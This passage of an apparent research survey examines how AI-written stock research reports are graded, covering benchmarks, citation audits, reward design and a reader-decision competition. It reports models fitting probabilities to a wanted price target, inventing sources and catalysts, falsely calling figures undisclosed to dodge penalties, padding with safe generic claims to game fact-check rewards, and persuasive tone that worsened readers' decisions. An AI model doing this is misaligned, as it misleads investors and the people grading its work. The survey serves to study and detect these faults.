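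Share prices also move together, so 75 calls made in the same month provide as much evidence as a much smaller number of independent calls. If the correlation between outcomes were only 0.05, they would be equivalent to about 16 independent calls, and no number of calls from that month would be equivalent to more than 20. Waiting for the next report on each company adds little evidence. Morgan Stanley's analysts typically published a new one after 76 days, so consecutive 12-month forecasts cover mostly the same period. It therefore takes several different market years to find out whether the probabilities in AI reports are accurate, even though a developer can produce thousands of reports in an afternoon.

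### Filling in the format without a judgement

One way to game the format is to give a range so wide that the price will probably land inside it. Damodaran gives the example of a 50-dollar share that an analyst values at 80 dollars in the best case and 10 in the worst, which doesn't tell the reader whether to buy. The spread is 1.56 by Bochkay and Joos's measure, more than double the average. Rewarding narrow ranges doesn't solve the problem. Jiang and colleagues found that their rubric gave points for a tight forecast that missed.

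A model can also write 25/50/25 for every company. These weights would be well calibrated if a quarter of all shares ended up in the bear band and a quarter in the bull band, even though they contain no information about any particular company. The model's average Brier score would be 0.625. If half of the companies really had odds of 40/50/10 and the other half 10/50/40, a model that could tell them apart would get a better (lower) score of 0.58. Because good calibration alone doesn't show skill, a grader should compare a model's score with the score that 25/50/25 would get on the same companies.

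A model can pick a target first and then work out the weights that produce it. To justify 115 dollars with Answer C's three values and the base case left at 50%, it only has to solve one equation, which gives 31.25% for the bull case and 18.75% for the bear case. Rounded to 31% and 19%, these weights give 114.80 dollars and look carefully considered. However, no set of weights can produce a target outside the range of the three values. To reach Answer B's target of 160 dollars with weights of 25/50/25, the model would have to raise the bull value from 150 to 350 dollars, which a reader is more likely to question.

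Finally, a report can present three well-argued cases and not choose among them, like the careful version of Answer A. Some human analysts did much the same. Hashim and Strong had to discard reports that contained scenarios but no target price.

### Prompts that ask for scenarios

Some published prompts already try to prevent these faults. One is *Investing bull-bear*, from the financial data company Daloopa, which instructs an AI agent to collect eight quarters of a company's results and build each case from that company's separate lines of business, using its historical highs and lows as anchors. The agent must give reasons for its probability weights and is told "Don't default to 25/50/25". It is also told not to split the difference to seem balanced, because the reader needs an honest assessment, "not diplomatic equivocation".

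Yet Daloopa doesn't ask for a rating or for a share value in each scenario. The agent has to name the most likely scenario and the one the market seems to expect, but it can follow every instruction without telling the reader whether to buy. Daloopa also tells the agent to give the bull case more weight when recent results are accelerating, which is risky because the share price may already reflect that.

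Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, hosts a test prompt about a fictional firm called Nexora Systems. The prompt gives the sales and valuation multiple for each case, and the model sets the probabilities and computes the weighted price. The model must then choose one of three verdicts: approve for further research, more evidence required, or reject. "No edge" is an acceptable conclusion. The prompt also contains a rumour of a 900-million-dollar contract, which the model must not treat as fact, so Answer B's mistake would be easy to spot.

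The numbers undermine the test, however. Nexora's shares cost 42 dollars, and the formula in the prompt gives these values:

| Case | Calculation (millions of dollars and shares) | Value per share | Return |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Bear | (1,780 × 3.0 + 620 − 410) / 120 | $46.25 | +10% |
| Base | (2,050 × 4.8 + 620 − 410) / 120 | $83.75 | +99% |
| Bull | (2,350 × 6.2 + 620 − 410) / 120 | $123.17 | +193% |

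Even the bear case produces a gain, because it assumes that investors will pay 3.0 times sales for a business they now value at 2.4 times. The share is a buy under the 10% rule whatever probabilities a model assigns to the scenarios. A good analyst would object that this is not really a bear case, but a model can do every calculation correctly without identifying the problem.

Artificial Analysis' *Analyst Benchmark* fixes the probabilities at 30% bear, 50% base and 20% bull. Its fictional company, Meridian Edge Systems, trades at $50 a share and is one of two finalists for a $720 million contract. Its chance of winning is 5% in the bear case, 25% in the base case and 60% in the bull case, or 26% overall. Winning or losing the contract in each case gives six possible outcomes, with a probability-weighted share price of $58.54. If the company has no chance of winning, the weighted price is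 $56.79.

The contract therefore adds only 1.74 dollars to the expected value of a share. A model that assumed a 50% chance because there are two finalists would get 3.20 dollars, nearly twice as much. This is a good check on how a report handles a real but uncertain catalyst. Every figure has one correct answer, so a program could mark them without an LLM judge. However, the prompt only tests whether a model can use probabilities, not whether it can come up with sensible ones.

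### Criteria for each fault

Deep FinResearch Bench caps the grades of reports that lack quantified scenarios, which rewards a model for including them. The criteria below illustrate how a rubric could go further.

| Fault | Criterion | What an LLM judge can verify from the text |
|---|---|---|
| Range too wide to fail | Derives the bull and bear values from stated sales, margins and multiples that could occur together | Whether the derivation is there and adds up, but not whether the width is right |
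| Stock weights | Gives a reason specific to the company for each probability | Whether a reason is there, but not whether it produced the number |
| Weights solved backwards | States a target equal to the weighted average, and how far the weights could move before the rating changes | The arithmetic, but not which number came first |
| No choice among the cases | Gives one rating, which follows from the target and a stated threshold | All of it |
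| Movable boundaries | Gives a price band for each case and a date, with no gaps or overlaps | All of it |
| Wrong probabilities | Scores better than stock weights over many calls | None of it |

Answer C would fail the fourth criterion only because it doesn't state its threshold. It would fail the fifth because it gives three values but no bands, and it would lose credit on the third because it doesn't mention that a one-point change in probability changes its rating. All three faults would take a sentence or two to fix.

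Some faults don't show in the text, so a grader needs other evidence to find them. It could check the width of a range against option prices, which Chen and colleagues found to be a strong predictor of later variance. *An Accounting-Based Measure of Valuation Uncertainty* (Golubov and Konstantinidi, 2026) offers an alternative that works even for companies without traded shares. The method values a company at the 25th and 75th percentiles of its peers' multiples and uses the gap between the two values as a measure of uncertainty. This gap helped explain the price ranges that companies announced before going public and the fair-value ranges that advisers gave in takeovers. A bull–bear range several times wider than such a benchmark would need a special reason.

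A program can detect default scenario probabilities by counting how often the same three numbers recur across hundreds of reports. Probabilities chosen to produce a wanted price target are harder to detect, because a model can settle on the target before it starts writing, regardless of section order. A developer could test for this by running the model twice on the same evidence, once with a wanted target in the prompt and once without. If the probabilities shift to meet the target, the model is fitting them to it rather than estimating how likely each scenario is.

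## Fact checks of confident reports: invented figures, catalysts and sources

A report can argue three scenarios well and still mislead its reader because the company never signed the contract behind the bull case. A grader can catch this only by checking the report against outside evidence, and many graders are given only the report. Researchers who checked AI-written reports against filings or cited pages found many wrong figures and bad citations, but they have hardly measured invented catalysts. Penalizing unsupported claims can help, but it can also teach a model to claim very little.

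### Four faults that pass for evidence

Answer B, the fictional buy recommendation with a $160 target, cites a large new contract that doesn't exist. The following variations on the contract show less obvious ways support can be false.

| Fault | Example | How a checker could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented event or figure | The company never signed the contract | Search filings and news for it |
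| Wrong date or figure | The contract is real but two years old, or worth a tenth as much | Compare each detail with a source |
| True claim, false citation | The contract is real, but the linked page doesn't mention it | Open the link, then look for another source |
| Forecast presented as fact | Analysts expect the company to win the contract, and the report treats it as won | Check the wording and date of the source |

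A false citation for a true claim wastes the reader's time and makes the report harder to trust, but it doesn't change what the share is worth. An old contract presented as a catalyst is worse, because the share price probably reflects it already.

Treating a forecast as fact can distort a valuation even when every number is real. In Artificial Analysis's test about the fictional Meridian Edge Systems, a 26% chance of winning a contract adds $1.74 to the expected value of a share. A model that treated the win as certain would add more than three times as much.

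### Why a judge that sees only the report misses them

If two reports on different companies make the same claim about a signed contract in identical words, and only one of the companies signed, a judge that sees only the text has no basis for scoring them differently. It might remember a famous event from its training data, but a catalyst is usually recent news that the data may not include.

Some judges' instructions make the problem worse by rewarding specific detail. *ICBCBench* (Li, Tang and colleagues, June 2026), a benchmark led by the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, used Gemini 3.1 Pro to grade financial research reports against expert rubrics. The judge gets the rubric and the report but no sources. It may award points only for "specific data, factual citations, or complete logical chains found in the report", and none for merely mentioning a concept.

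Rewarding specific claims is a reasonable defence against padding. But a sentence about a 900-million-dollar contract that will raise sales by 12% is more likely to earn points than one about growing demand, even if the contract doesn't exist. An honest model that can't find a figure can't be as specific.

Human graders also miss invented details unless they look them up. Li and colleagues found that their LLM judges agreed with financial experts on 72.9% of pairs of reports, about as often as the experts agreed with each other. This agreement is evidence that the judges read the rubric correctly, but not that the reports are accurate.

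### ICBCBench: good reports and wrong answers

ICBCBench tests factual accuracy separately. Its public set has 40 short-answer factual questions and 20 research report tasks in each of two languages, English and Chinese. Kimi-k2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 81.0 out of 100 on the rubrics for English reports, the fourth-highest score among 19 systems. It correctly answered only 7 of the 40 English factual questions (17.5%).

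The factual questions and the reports were separate tasks, so the result doesn't mean that four-fifths of the claims in Kimi's reports were false. One factual question asked which stock exchange operator had agreed to buy the fund platform Allfunds, and how many assets the platform administered. One report task asked for an analysis of how banks run their digital operations. A model without a good search tool could get the first wrong and still write a sound report on the second.

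The results for GPT-5.5 are more informative because they compare the same model with and without DeerFlow, a framework that lets a model search the web and open pages. With DeerFlow, its factual score on the English questions nearly doubled, from 27.5% to 52.5% correct, but its score on the report rubrics rose only from 78.4 to 81.1.

Li and colleagues call the two abilities "orthogonal" in their text but claim a strong positive correlation between them in a caption. Across the 19 systems, the English rubric scores and the factual scores correlate weakly, at about 0.26.

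The models also had to state their confidence in each factual answer. Li and colleagues sorted the answers by confidence, divided them into groups of ten, and compared each group's average confidence with its proportion of correct answers. The calibration error is the root mean square of these differences, so a perfectly calibrated model would score 0%.

| System | English report rubrics (0–100) | Factual questions right, both languages | Calibration error, both languages |
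|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.6 | 22.5% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.5 in DeerFlow | 81.1 | 56.3% | 47.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.4 | 27.5% | 52.3% |
| Kimi-k2.5 | 81.0 | 13.8% | 77.6% |

A reader who saw only the rubric scores would think these four systems about equally good. Yet Kimi must have been highly confident in answers that were mostly wrong. Claude was wrong on more than three-quarters of the questions but had the lowest calibration error of all 19 systems, presumably because it often admitted doubt. (The errors may be somewhat too high, because the judge recorded 100% confidence whenever an answer stated none.)

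ICBCBench checks citations, but they make up only 10% of a report's total score, and source quality makes up another 10%. Both entries are blank for 16 of the 19 systems, and their totals match a score of zero on each. Kimi still got 64.8 points for its English reports. Google's research agent also got 64.8, even though on average 57% of its citations supported the claims attached to them.

### The claim audit in Deep FinResearch Bench

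Haque and colleagues checked citations more thoroughly, in an audit separate from their grades for writing and forecasting. GPT-5 extracted each cited factual claim and its citation from the agents' reports, about 19 to 27 per report. GPT-4.1 then read the cited page and decided whether it supported the claim. If the page didn't load properly, GPT-4o searched the web for the cited source. These are the results for reports in Firm A's format.

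| Agent | Citation supports the claim | "Hallucination" | Couldn't be verified |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI | 86.0% | 11.2% | 2.9% |
| Perplexity | 75.6% | 18.5% | 5.9% |
| Gemini | 69.6% | 17.3% | 13.1% |
| Grok | 53.2% | 34.1% | 12.7% |

The "hallucination" rate, 34.1% for Grok, is the share of claims that don't appear in the sources cited for them, so it includes true claims with the wrong citation. For example, one agent correctly wrote that Amazon had about 10.6 billion shares outstanding, but the page it cited didn't mention the number of shares.

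In another report, an agent wrote that Synopsys's takeover of Ansys was worth about 35 billion dollars. The figure was also correct, but the link it cited led to an error page. Haque and colleagues searched an archive of old web pages and concluded that the page had never existed. The agent had apparently made up the source, even though real ones were available.

A third report wrongly dated the end of a British competition investigation into Amazon to February 2024, but the government page it cited gave 3 November. An investor would probably lose little from this mistake, but a three-month error in the date of an upcoming court ruling could put the catalyst on the wrong side of an earnings release.

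Haque and colleagues also sorted the numerical errors by subject. In errors about guidance, forecasts and price targets, an agent attributed a prediction to a source that didn't contain it. These accounted for 3.1% of the errors by OpenAI's agent (consistent with one error out of 32), 13.7% of Grok's, 15.2% of Perplexity's and 17.3% of Gemini's. The audit can show whether a company forecast growth of 8%, but not whether the company will achieve it.

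Other subjects caused more errors. Environmental and social performance scores made up the largest share of errors for OpenAI's agent, at 31%, while figures from financial statements made up the largest share for Grok and Perplexity, at 23% and 24%. A wrong revenue figure is more likely to change a rating than a wrong environmental score, but the audit counts them equally.

The report's format strongly affected how many claims had supporting citations. When Gemini's agent followed Firm B's format, the share of supported claims fell from 69.6% to 45.0%, mostly because 43.3% of its claims had links that the checker couldn't use. Grok's agent cited reputable sites more often in Firm B's format than in Firm A's (65% compared with 55%), but its share of supported claims fell from 53.2% to 40.6%.

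Professional analysts often don't cite sources, so Haque and colleagues had to check the analysts' reports differently. GPT-5.2 extracted the claims and searched the open web for evidence. It confirmed 75.9% of the claims in Firm A's reports, could not verify 19.4% and marked 4.7% as errors. Some of these errors were rounding differences or conflicts between sources. For example, one analyst put Johnson & Johnson's purchase of Momenta Pharmaceuticals at $6 billion, while the press release gave $6.5 billion.

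The 86.0% for OpenAI's agent and the 75.9% for Firm A don't show that the agent was more accurate, because an agent's claim passed if the cited page supported it, while an analyst's claim passed if the checker could find support anywhere. Analysts may also use private data that no web search can find. The results for Firm B are of little use because the three percentages add up to only 56%.

### Errors in stock picks by four chatbots

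Neither benchmark measures how factual errors affect investment returns. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, who work at Spain's securities regulator, the CNMV, but wrote in a personal capacity, collected some evidence on this. At the start of each month from April 2025 to January 2026, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to score the 35 companies in Spain's main share index. They used a simple question, a detailed prompt with a scoring formula, and that detailed prompt followed by a person correcting the model's mistakes.

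The fact checks found many kinds of mistakes. In one case, a model used a closing price of 18.40 that didn't appear in any available data. In another, a model mistook the accounts of Amadeus Fire for those of Amadeus IT, a different company. One model turned a source's opinion that a company was "overvalued" into a factual claim that its shares cost 22 times earnings. Some models admitted an error when challenged but kept using the wrong figure.

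Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk call this combination of polished writing and poor analysis a "fluency trap". They don't report how often each mistake occurred, because the rates depend so much on the prompt and the model. Later versions of the models made fewer mistakes, but every type still occurred in January 2026.

To test the picks, they simulated buying the five highest-scoring shares each month and betting against the five lowest-scoring. With the simple question, the portfolios beat the index by an average of 0.35% a month, which was indistinguishable from zero. The detailed prompt raised this to 2.2%, and human corrections raised it to 3.0%.

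The corrections may therefore have improved the picks, but ten months is a short test. They also didn't make the model better at predicting whether a share would beat the index. It was right for 57.9% of shares before the corrections and 57.1% after.

Nobody seems to have counted how often models invent catalysts for stock picks without being asked to. *Your AI, Not Your View* (2025), a study of bias in models' investment analysis, includes a prompt that instructs a model to invent two plausible company events to support a given recommendation on a given company. Each event must be able to move the share price by exactly 5%.

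This was deliberate test material, so it doesn't measure how often models fabricate on their own. But it shows that a model can attach "5%" to any event, so a precise effect on the share price is poor evidence that a catalyst is real. A model that chooses a buy rating before looking for reasons is in a similar position to one given this prompt.

### Checking every claim

The most direct remedy is to split a report into claims and check each one. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (Luo, Gong and colleagues, 2026) did this for 1,440 memos that four AI agents wrote about 30 large companies over 12 quarters. The agents could use only a set of official documents for each company and quarter, and a program checked 77,272 claims against those documents.

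| Agent | Claims contradicted | Memos with at least one | Contradicted claims per affected memo | False "not disclosed" statements |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 1.77% | 36.9% | 3.02 | 132 |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 1.28% | 40.6% | 1.57 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.17% | 40.3% | 1.41 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 1.19% | 41.1% | 1.54 | 2 |

Fewer than one claim in 50 contradicted the documents, yet about four memos in ten contained at least one such claim. If every claim had the same independent probability p of being wrong, a memo with n claims would contain an error with probability

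1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For Codex, with 63 claims per memo, this gives 68%. The actual figure was 37%, because its errors were concentrated in fewer memos, 25 of which had six or more errors. A grader who reported only the error rate per claim would miss how many memos had errors and how concentrated those errors were.

People reviewed 200 of the contradicted claims and agreed with the program on 94%. It is less clear how many errors the program missed. Luo and colleagues describe an audit of claims the program accepted, but the paper has unfilled placeholders where the results should be.

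The program counts a claim as refuted only if a document contradicts it. Luo and colleagues warn that a later event presented as established fact can therefore be marked only "unverified", even if the memo's whole outlook depends on it. An invented contract would probably get the same label, because company documents don't mention contracts that were never signed. A checker should require positive evidence that a catalyst happened. It could also recalculate the rating without the catalyst to see how much the rating depends on it.

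A check that takes less work is to look for numbers that don't appear in the source material. Sinha, Palacharla and Jagadeeshan, in *Agentic LLMs for Analyst-Style Financial Insights*, added this check to a system that writes investment reports from earnings calls, after finding that it sometimes invented figures. Their program flags any number in the report that is missing from a summary of the call. It would catch a made-up closing price if the summary was accurate.

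A check for invented figures would miss a real number used in the wrong place, which may be the more common fault. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labelled 256 numerical claims in research papers written by AI agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. Those papers weren't about finance, but quarterly and annual figures are easy to confuse in the same way.

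A Home Depot memo by Codex, which Luo and colleagues print as an example, puts quarterly sales at 39.7 billion dollars for the whole company but at 52.8 billion for building materials alone, presumably because the second figure covers the full year. Both figures would pass a check that only looked for matching numbers. To try to avoid this, Luo and colleagues' program also compares the company, the period and the accounting definition, but it sometimes checks a quarterly figure against annual evidence.

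### Dated sources

Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk recommend that models give a source and its publication date for every number. A date makes it easier to see that a contract is two years old or that a price and an earnings figure come from different years. They add that someone must check the citations independently, because models also invent references and misread real ones.

Giving a model official documents instead of leaving it to search the web has mixed results. When Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk added company filings to the simple question, the average excess return rose from 0.35% to 1.0% a month. With human corrections, adding filings lowered the return from 3.0% to 2.0%, largely because DeepSeek often failed to read long documents in full. Without DeepSeek, the return with filings and corrections was 2.9%.

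Filings can also be out of date. A contract that a company announced this morning may be real and important but absent from its latest quarterly report. A checker that accepted only filings would reject the kind of news that moves share prices, so a checker should also accept company announcements and reliable news reports published before the date of the recommendation.

### Whether penalties bring back vagueness

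Suppose a relevant number earns a points if a source supports it and loses b points if none does. A model that wants the highest expected score should include the number only if its chance of being supported is above

b / (a + b)

If a supported number earns one point and an unsupported number loses one, including a number raises the expected score only when it is more than 50% likely to be supported. If the penalty rises to three points, that threshold becomes 75%. If supported numbers earn nothing, a report scores best by including no numbers. An accuracy rate also rewards leaving claims out, because a report with one safe claim scores 100%.

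Training experiments outside finance have produced this kind of behaviour. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) found that a model trained without a reward for relevance added true but general statements that had little to do with the question. In one version, a judge preferred its answers to the original model's only 36.9% of the time. When training rewarded both factual accuracy and relevance, the figure rose to 54.4%, and the answers were more accurate and detailed than the original model's.

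*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) reports a similar problem in reasoning. When a model earned a point for each sentence faithful to its source and lost one for each unfaithful sentence, it began to write correct sentences that added no information. The remedy was a further penalty for repeating the same point. In a stock report, a model could raise its accuracy score by restating last year's revenue in every section.

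Rewarding refusals can also backfire. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" early in training, when a model rarely gets difficult questions right and may learn to refuse before it learns to answer. If 14 of the 16 answers in a group are wrong and earn 0, and the other two are refusals that earn 0.4, the GRPO formula gives a push of 2.65 towards each refusal. The push would be just as strong if a refusal earned only 0.04.

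*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for saying "I don't know" could substantially reduce wrong answers without badly hurting performance, especially in larger models. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) adjusts the reward for each question according to how often the model answered it correctly before this training, and lowers the reward when the model refuses too often. In stock reports, this method would give the model less incentive to refuse when a company has clear accounts than when its auditor has just resigned.

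Another approach is to increase the penalty as the model improves. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a medical model, applies the full penalty for false claims only once an answer does well enough on the task. This gives a weak model room to learn, but in finance it would also reduce the penalty for an invented contract in a poor report. A developer who used it would still need a strict fact check before showing the reports to investors.

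An instruction can make a model leave out available facts. Luo and colleagues told their agents not to give ratings or price targets, and to write "not disclosed" for information they couldn't find. Codex wrote this 132 times about figures that were in the documents, and these errors made up a third of its contradicted claims. Three sections of the Home Depot memo listed comparable sales growth as "not disclosed", although the earnings release gave it as 0.8%.

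Under the same instructions, the other three agents wrongly reported a figure as unavailable only twice between them, so caution doesn't have to produce this error. A checker has to verify claims that a figure is unavailable as well as the numbers in a report. Otherwise, a model can avoid the penalty for an unsupported number by falsely claiming that no number exists.

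## Earnings2Insights: reports judged by the decisions readers make

A report with no factual errors can still lead its reader to a bad decision. Earnings2Insights, a 2025 competition at the FinNLP workshop on financial language technology, therefore tested AI-written reports on people. Twelve teams built systems that turned earnings call transcripts into investment reports, and readers used each report to decide whether to buy or sell the share. Several teams told their models to be persuasive, but the most persuasive reports didn't reliably lead to the best decisions.

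### How readers' choices became scores

In the *Earnings2Insights* competition (Takayanagi, Goldsack and colleagues, 2025), every team wrote reports on the same 64 calls. The organisers recruited 192 native English speakers in Britain and the United States through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. Each person read 12 reports in an hour, and three people read each report.

The readers chose buy, neutral or sell. The organisers measured the directional accuracy of the buys and sells after one, five and twenty business days, and averaged the three figures to get each team's final score. Readers also rated each report from 1 to 7 for clarity, logic, persuasiveness, readability and usefulness. An LLM judge, GPT-4.1, rated the same five qualities and compared the AI reports with reports by professional analysts.

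Directional accuracy leaves out neutral answers, so a report isn't penalized for leaving readers undecided. Suppose a hedged report and a firm one each go to 192 readers. The hedged report leaves 150 of them neutral, and 25 of the other 42 choose correctly, for an accuracy of 60%. All 192 readers of the firm report take a side, and 111 are right, for an accuracy of 58%. The hedged report scores higher even though far fewer of its readers chose correctly. If a neutral answer counted as half right, the hedged report would score 52%, below the firm one's 58%. Takayanagi and colleagues don't report how often readers chose neutral.

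Unsupported conviction can also score well. A reader with five minutes is unlikely to check the contract in Answer B, and if the share price happens to rise, her decision to buy counts as correct.

### The rankings

The table lists the teams by the accuracy of their readers' decisions. The last column shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred a team's report to the professional analyst's, leaving out ties.

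| Team | Decisions right, average | Right after one day | Right after one month | Persuasiveness (1–7) | LLM judge's win rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DKE | 58.1% | 59.6% | 57.0% | 5.95 | 78.3% |
| DataLovers | 57.9% | 59.7% | 52.9% | 5.32 | 34.5% |
| Jetsons | 57.1% | 60.7% | 55.2% | 5.81 | 76.2% |
| SigJBS | 54.5% | 60.9% | 51.2% | 5.59 | 52.6% |
| iiserb | 53.7% | 57.6% | 47.7% | 5.14 | 93.0% |
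| PassionAI | 53.7% | 58.8% | 46.6% | 4.39 | 36.5% |
| Finturbo | 52.4% | 50.4% | 50.0% | 4.90 | 16.9% |
| Bgreens | 52.2% | 46.9% | 51.6% | 5.51 | 61.5% |
| LangKG | 51.8% | 58.9% | 42.4% | 5.90 | 88.1% |
| SI4Fin | 51.5% | 52.5% | 49.7% | 5.60 | 95.6% |
| KrazyNLP | 47.1% | 51.4% | 37.5% | 5.21 | 96.2% |
| bds-LAB | 46.2% | 47.8% | 47.4% | 5.03 | 71.1% |

DKE came first for both accuracy and persuasiveness, but LangKG was second for persuasiveness and ninth for accuracy. The rank correlation between persuasiveness and accuracy is about 0.3, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. The correlation between the judge's win rate and accuracy is about −0.4. With only 12 teams, chance could easily produce either figure, so the safest conclusion is that neither persuasiveness nor the judge's win rate was a good guide to the readers' decisions.

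DataLovers best illustrates the gap between the judge's ratings and readers' decisions. *Meta Prompting for Analyst Report Generation* (Chatwal, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which according to the organisers ran on a Llama model with only about a billion parameters. GPT-4.1 gave DataLovers' reports the lowest average rating of any team's, yet people who read them made the second-best decisions.

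### How much could be luck

The accuracy differences are less certain than they appear in the table. If the three readers of a report usually agree, a score at one horizon depends on little more than 64 independent outcomes and has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so even the best one-day score, 60.9%, is less than two standard errors above 50%. The 64 outcomes also aren't fully independent, and, as in Deep FinResearch Bench, there is no always-buy baseline to show how much a rising market helped.

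Averaged over all 12 teams, readers were right 55.4% of the time after one day and 49.1% after a month. Any advantage the reports gave readers had disappeared within a month. An investment thesis usually takes longer than that to prove right or wrong, so the competition was a better test of whether readers could anticipate the first reaction to the news than of whether the analysis was sound.

Some of the models may also have been trained on text that revealed the outcomes. One of the earnings calls was held in 2021 by ABM Industries, a cleaning and maintenance company. At least two teams used GPT-4o, whose training data includes text published after that date and could have covered what happened to the company next.

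### Jetsons: an entry built to persuade

Jetsons, the team in third place, came from the fund manager Fidelity. Rallabandi, Kohli and colleagues (2025), in *Jetsons at the FinNLP-2025*, built four systems on GPT-4o: two that used a single writer agent and two that added reviewers. (An agent here is a model with a prompt that gives it a role.)

The simple writer is prompted to use "authoritative, confident language" and recommend going long (buying the share) or short (betting against it). The report must open with that recommendation and a conviction level, as in the prompt's example, "Long with high conviction". The writer is also told to acknowledge missing data and explain how it affects the analysis.

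The advanced writer gets the company's accounts for the current quarter, the previous one and the same quarter a year earlier. These help in a case like ABM's, where management described a strong quarter on the earnings call, with a 20% gain in adjusted earnings per share. The accounts show a net loss of $13.7 million, compared with a profit of $56.0 million a year earlier. But the prompt's template is the same for every company, so it includes loan-loss provisions and the net interest margin, which make sense for a bank but not for a cleaning company.

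The two systems with reviewers worked differently:

- In the simple loop, a "skeptical" panel checked the report for accuracy, completeness, realism, persuasiveness and transparency. The writer revised it until the panel found no flaws, or for at most three rounds.
- In the advanced loop, a financial expert, a risk analyst and an expert in persuasive writing each reviewed the report once. A rewriter then dealt with their comments.

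The simple loop checks the evidence more strictly, because the panel must trace each claim to the transcript or the accounts. In the advanced loop, the printed prompts for the reviewers and the rewriter contain only the report and the comments, not the transcript, so the financial expert has to check figures without seeing their source. If the persuasion expert asks for a stronger argument, the rewriter has no new facts to add and can only rephrase the report or invent something.

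Claude Sonnet 4 then graded the systems' reports on each call, and the team submitted the one with the highest grade. The rubric weighted accuracy at 25%, depth, the recommendation and coverage at 20% each, and structure at 15%. To be rated excellent, a recommendation needed a realistic price target, although neither writer was prompted to include one.

Jetsons came second in the readers' average rating, with 5.90 out of 7, and third for persuasiveness. Its readers were right 57.1% of the time on average. These are good results, but they don't show that the persuasion expert helped, because Rallabandi and colleagues report results only for the mixture of reports they submitted, not for each system. They also don't say how many reports came from each system.

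### Firmer calls or better evidence

The winning entry, DKE's system, makes it easier to separate persuasion from the quality of the recommendation. *FinDebate* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how five analyst agents write a draft and three more agents debate it. The debaters may add evidence and risks but can't change the recommendation. The last debater must "MAXIMIZE persuasive power for investor decision-making". The debate therefore can't correct a bad recommendation, although it may give the reader better reasons for a good one.

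The debate raised a GPT-4o judge's ratings by 0.17 to 0.29 points on a four-point scale, depending on which model wrote the reports. The recommendation didn't change, so the whole gain came from how the report argued for it. Cai and colleagues required the debaters to tie every addition to a reference, but didn't measure how much of the gain came from better evidence.

The prompts also fixed the stated confidence at 70–80% for the one-day call and 75% for the week and the month, whatever the company had reported. Readers' decisions were right 57.7% of the time after a week and 57.0% after a month. Readers didn't have to follow the recommendation, so comparing these figures with the stated confidence isn't an exact test of calibration. Readers learn nothing about a particular share from a 75% written into the template, even though Cai and colleagues describe their confidence levels as calibrated.

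LangKG, whose reports earned the highest average rating, let its model express more doubt. *LangKG at the FinNLP 2025* (Prasanna and Su, 2025) used conviction bands from 0 to 100%, with 50–69% for mixed signals that justify a smaller position. Each report also had to state what would change the recommendation. The model still had to choose long or short at every horizon, and the reports' readers were right only 42.4% of the time after a month.

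All three teams' prompts pushed the model to make firm recommendations. Some also gave it better material, such as ABM's accounts, but no team measured whether optimising for persuasion improved the evidence.

### The same stance in a stronger tone

An earlier experiment kept the recommendation fixed and made the argument more promotional. In *Can GPT-4 Sway Experts' Investment Decisions?*, Takayanagi, Takamura and colleagues (2025) recruited five experts with more than five years in finance and eight students with a finance background. Each participant read a neutral summary of an earnings call, without the company's name, and predicted whether the share price would rise or fall over three days. They then read a second document arguing for one side and could change their prediction.

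That document was a professional analyst's report, an analysis by GPT-4, or a promotion GPT-4 wrote when prompted to act as a stock promoter. The table shows how often participants changed their minds after reading GPT-4's versions.

| Readers and stance | Analysis | Promotion |
|---|---:|---:|
| Experts, favourable to the share | 13.6% | 31.8% |
| Experts, unfavourable | 16.7% | 36.4% |
| Students, favourable | 11.8% | 18.9% |
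| Students, unfavourable | 50.0% | 42.9% |

The promotional version more than doubled the rate for experts (p = 0.037) but had no consistent effect on students. The p-value probably overstates the certainty, because it comes from repeated answers by only five experts. GPT-4 could also choose different facts for the two versions, so the experiment varied more than tone.

Yet the experts rated the promotion as only slightly more convincing than the analysis, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.80, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A rubric based on how convincing they found the argument would barely have separated two texts that had very different effects on their decisions. Observing what readers do can reveal an influence that they don't report and may not notice.

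The second document persuaded readers, but their accuracy fell. Experts were right 61.3% of the time after the neutral summary and 44.7% after the second document, while students' accuracy fell from 61.2% to 45.8%. These figures cover both the analysts' reports and GPT-4's. GPT-4 argued for whichever side the prompt named, so readers who followed it would tend towards 50% accuracy. The researchers also picked cases where a second document changed a forecasting model's prediction, so the effect on ordinary reports may be smaller.

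Students found GPT-4's analysis more convincing than the analysts' reports (4.13 against 3.22), but experts preferred the analysts' reports (3.48 against 2.80). Earnings2Insights didn't require its readers to know anything about finance, so their ratings may be closer to the students' than to a fund manager's.

In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and Sanz-Cruzado, 2025), 64 people took investment advice from language models with different personalities. They liked and trusted an extroverted adviser more, although its advice was worse.

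### How LLM judges treat hedged wording

If LLM judges also prefer a confident tone, training against their grades will teach models to sound more certain. *EMBER*, a 2024 benchmark, tested for this preference by adding phrases such as "I'm not sure" or "very confidently" to answers without changing their content. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports the results for five judges, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o.

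The judges had the correct answer and only had to decide whether a model's answer matched it. Llama 3 8B accepted 95.0% of one model's correct answers when they were stated plainly but 47.8% when they expressed doubt. For the larger Llama 3 70B, the rate fell from 94.8% to 91.8%. Human judges showed no bias against answers that expressed doubt. Both Llama models were outdated by 2026, and the difference between them gave some reason to hope that better judges would ignore hedging.

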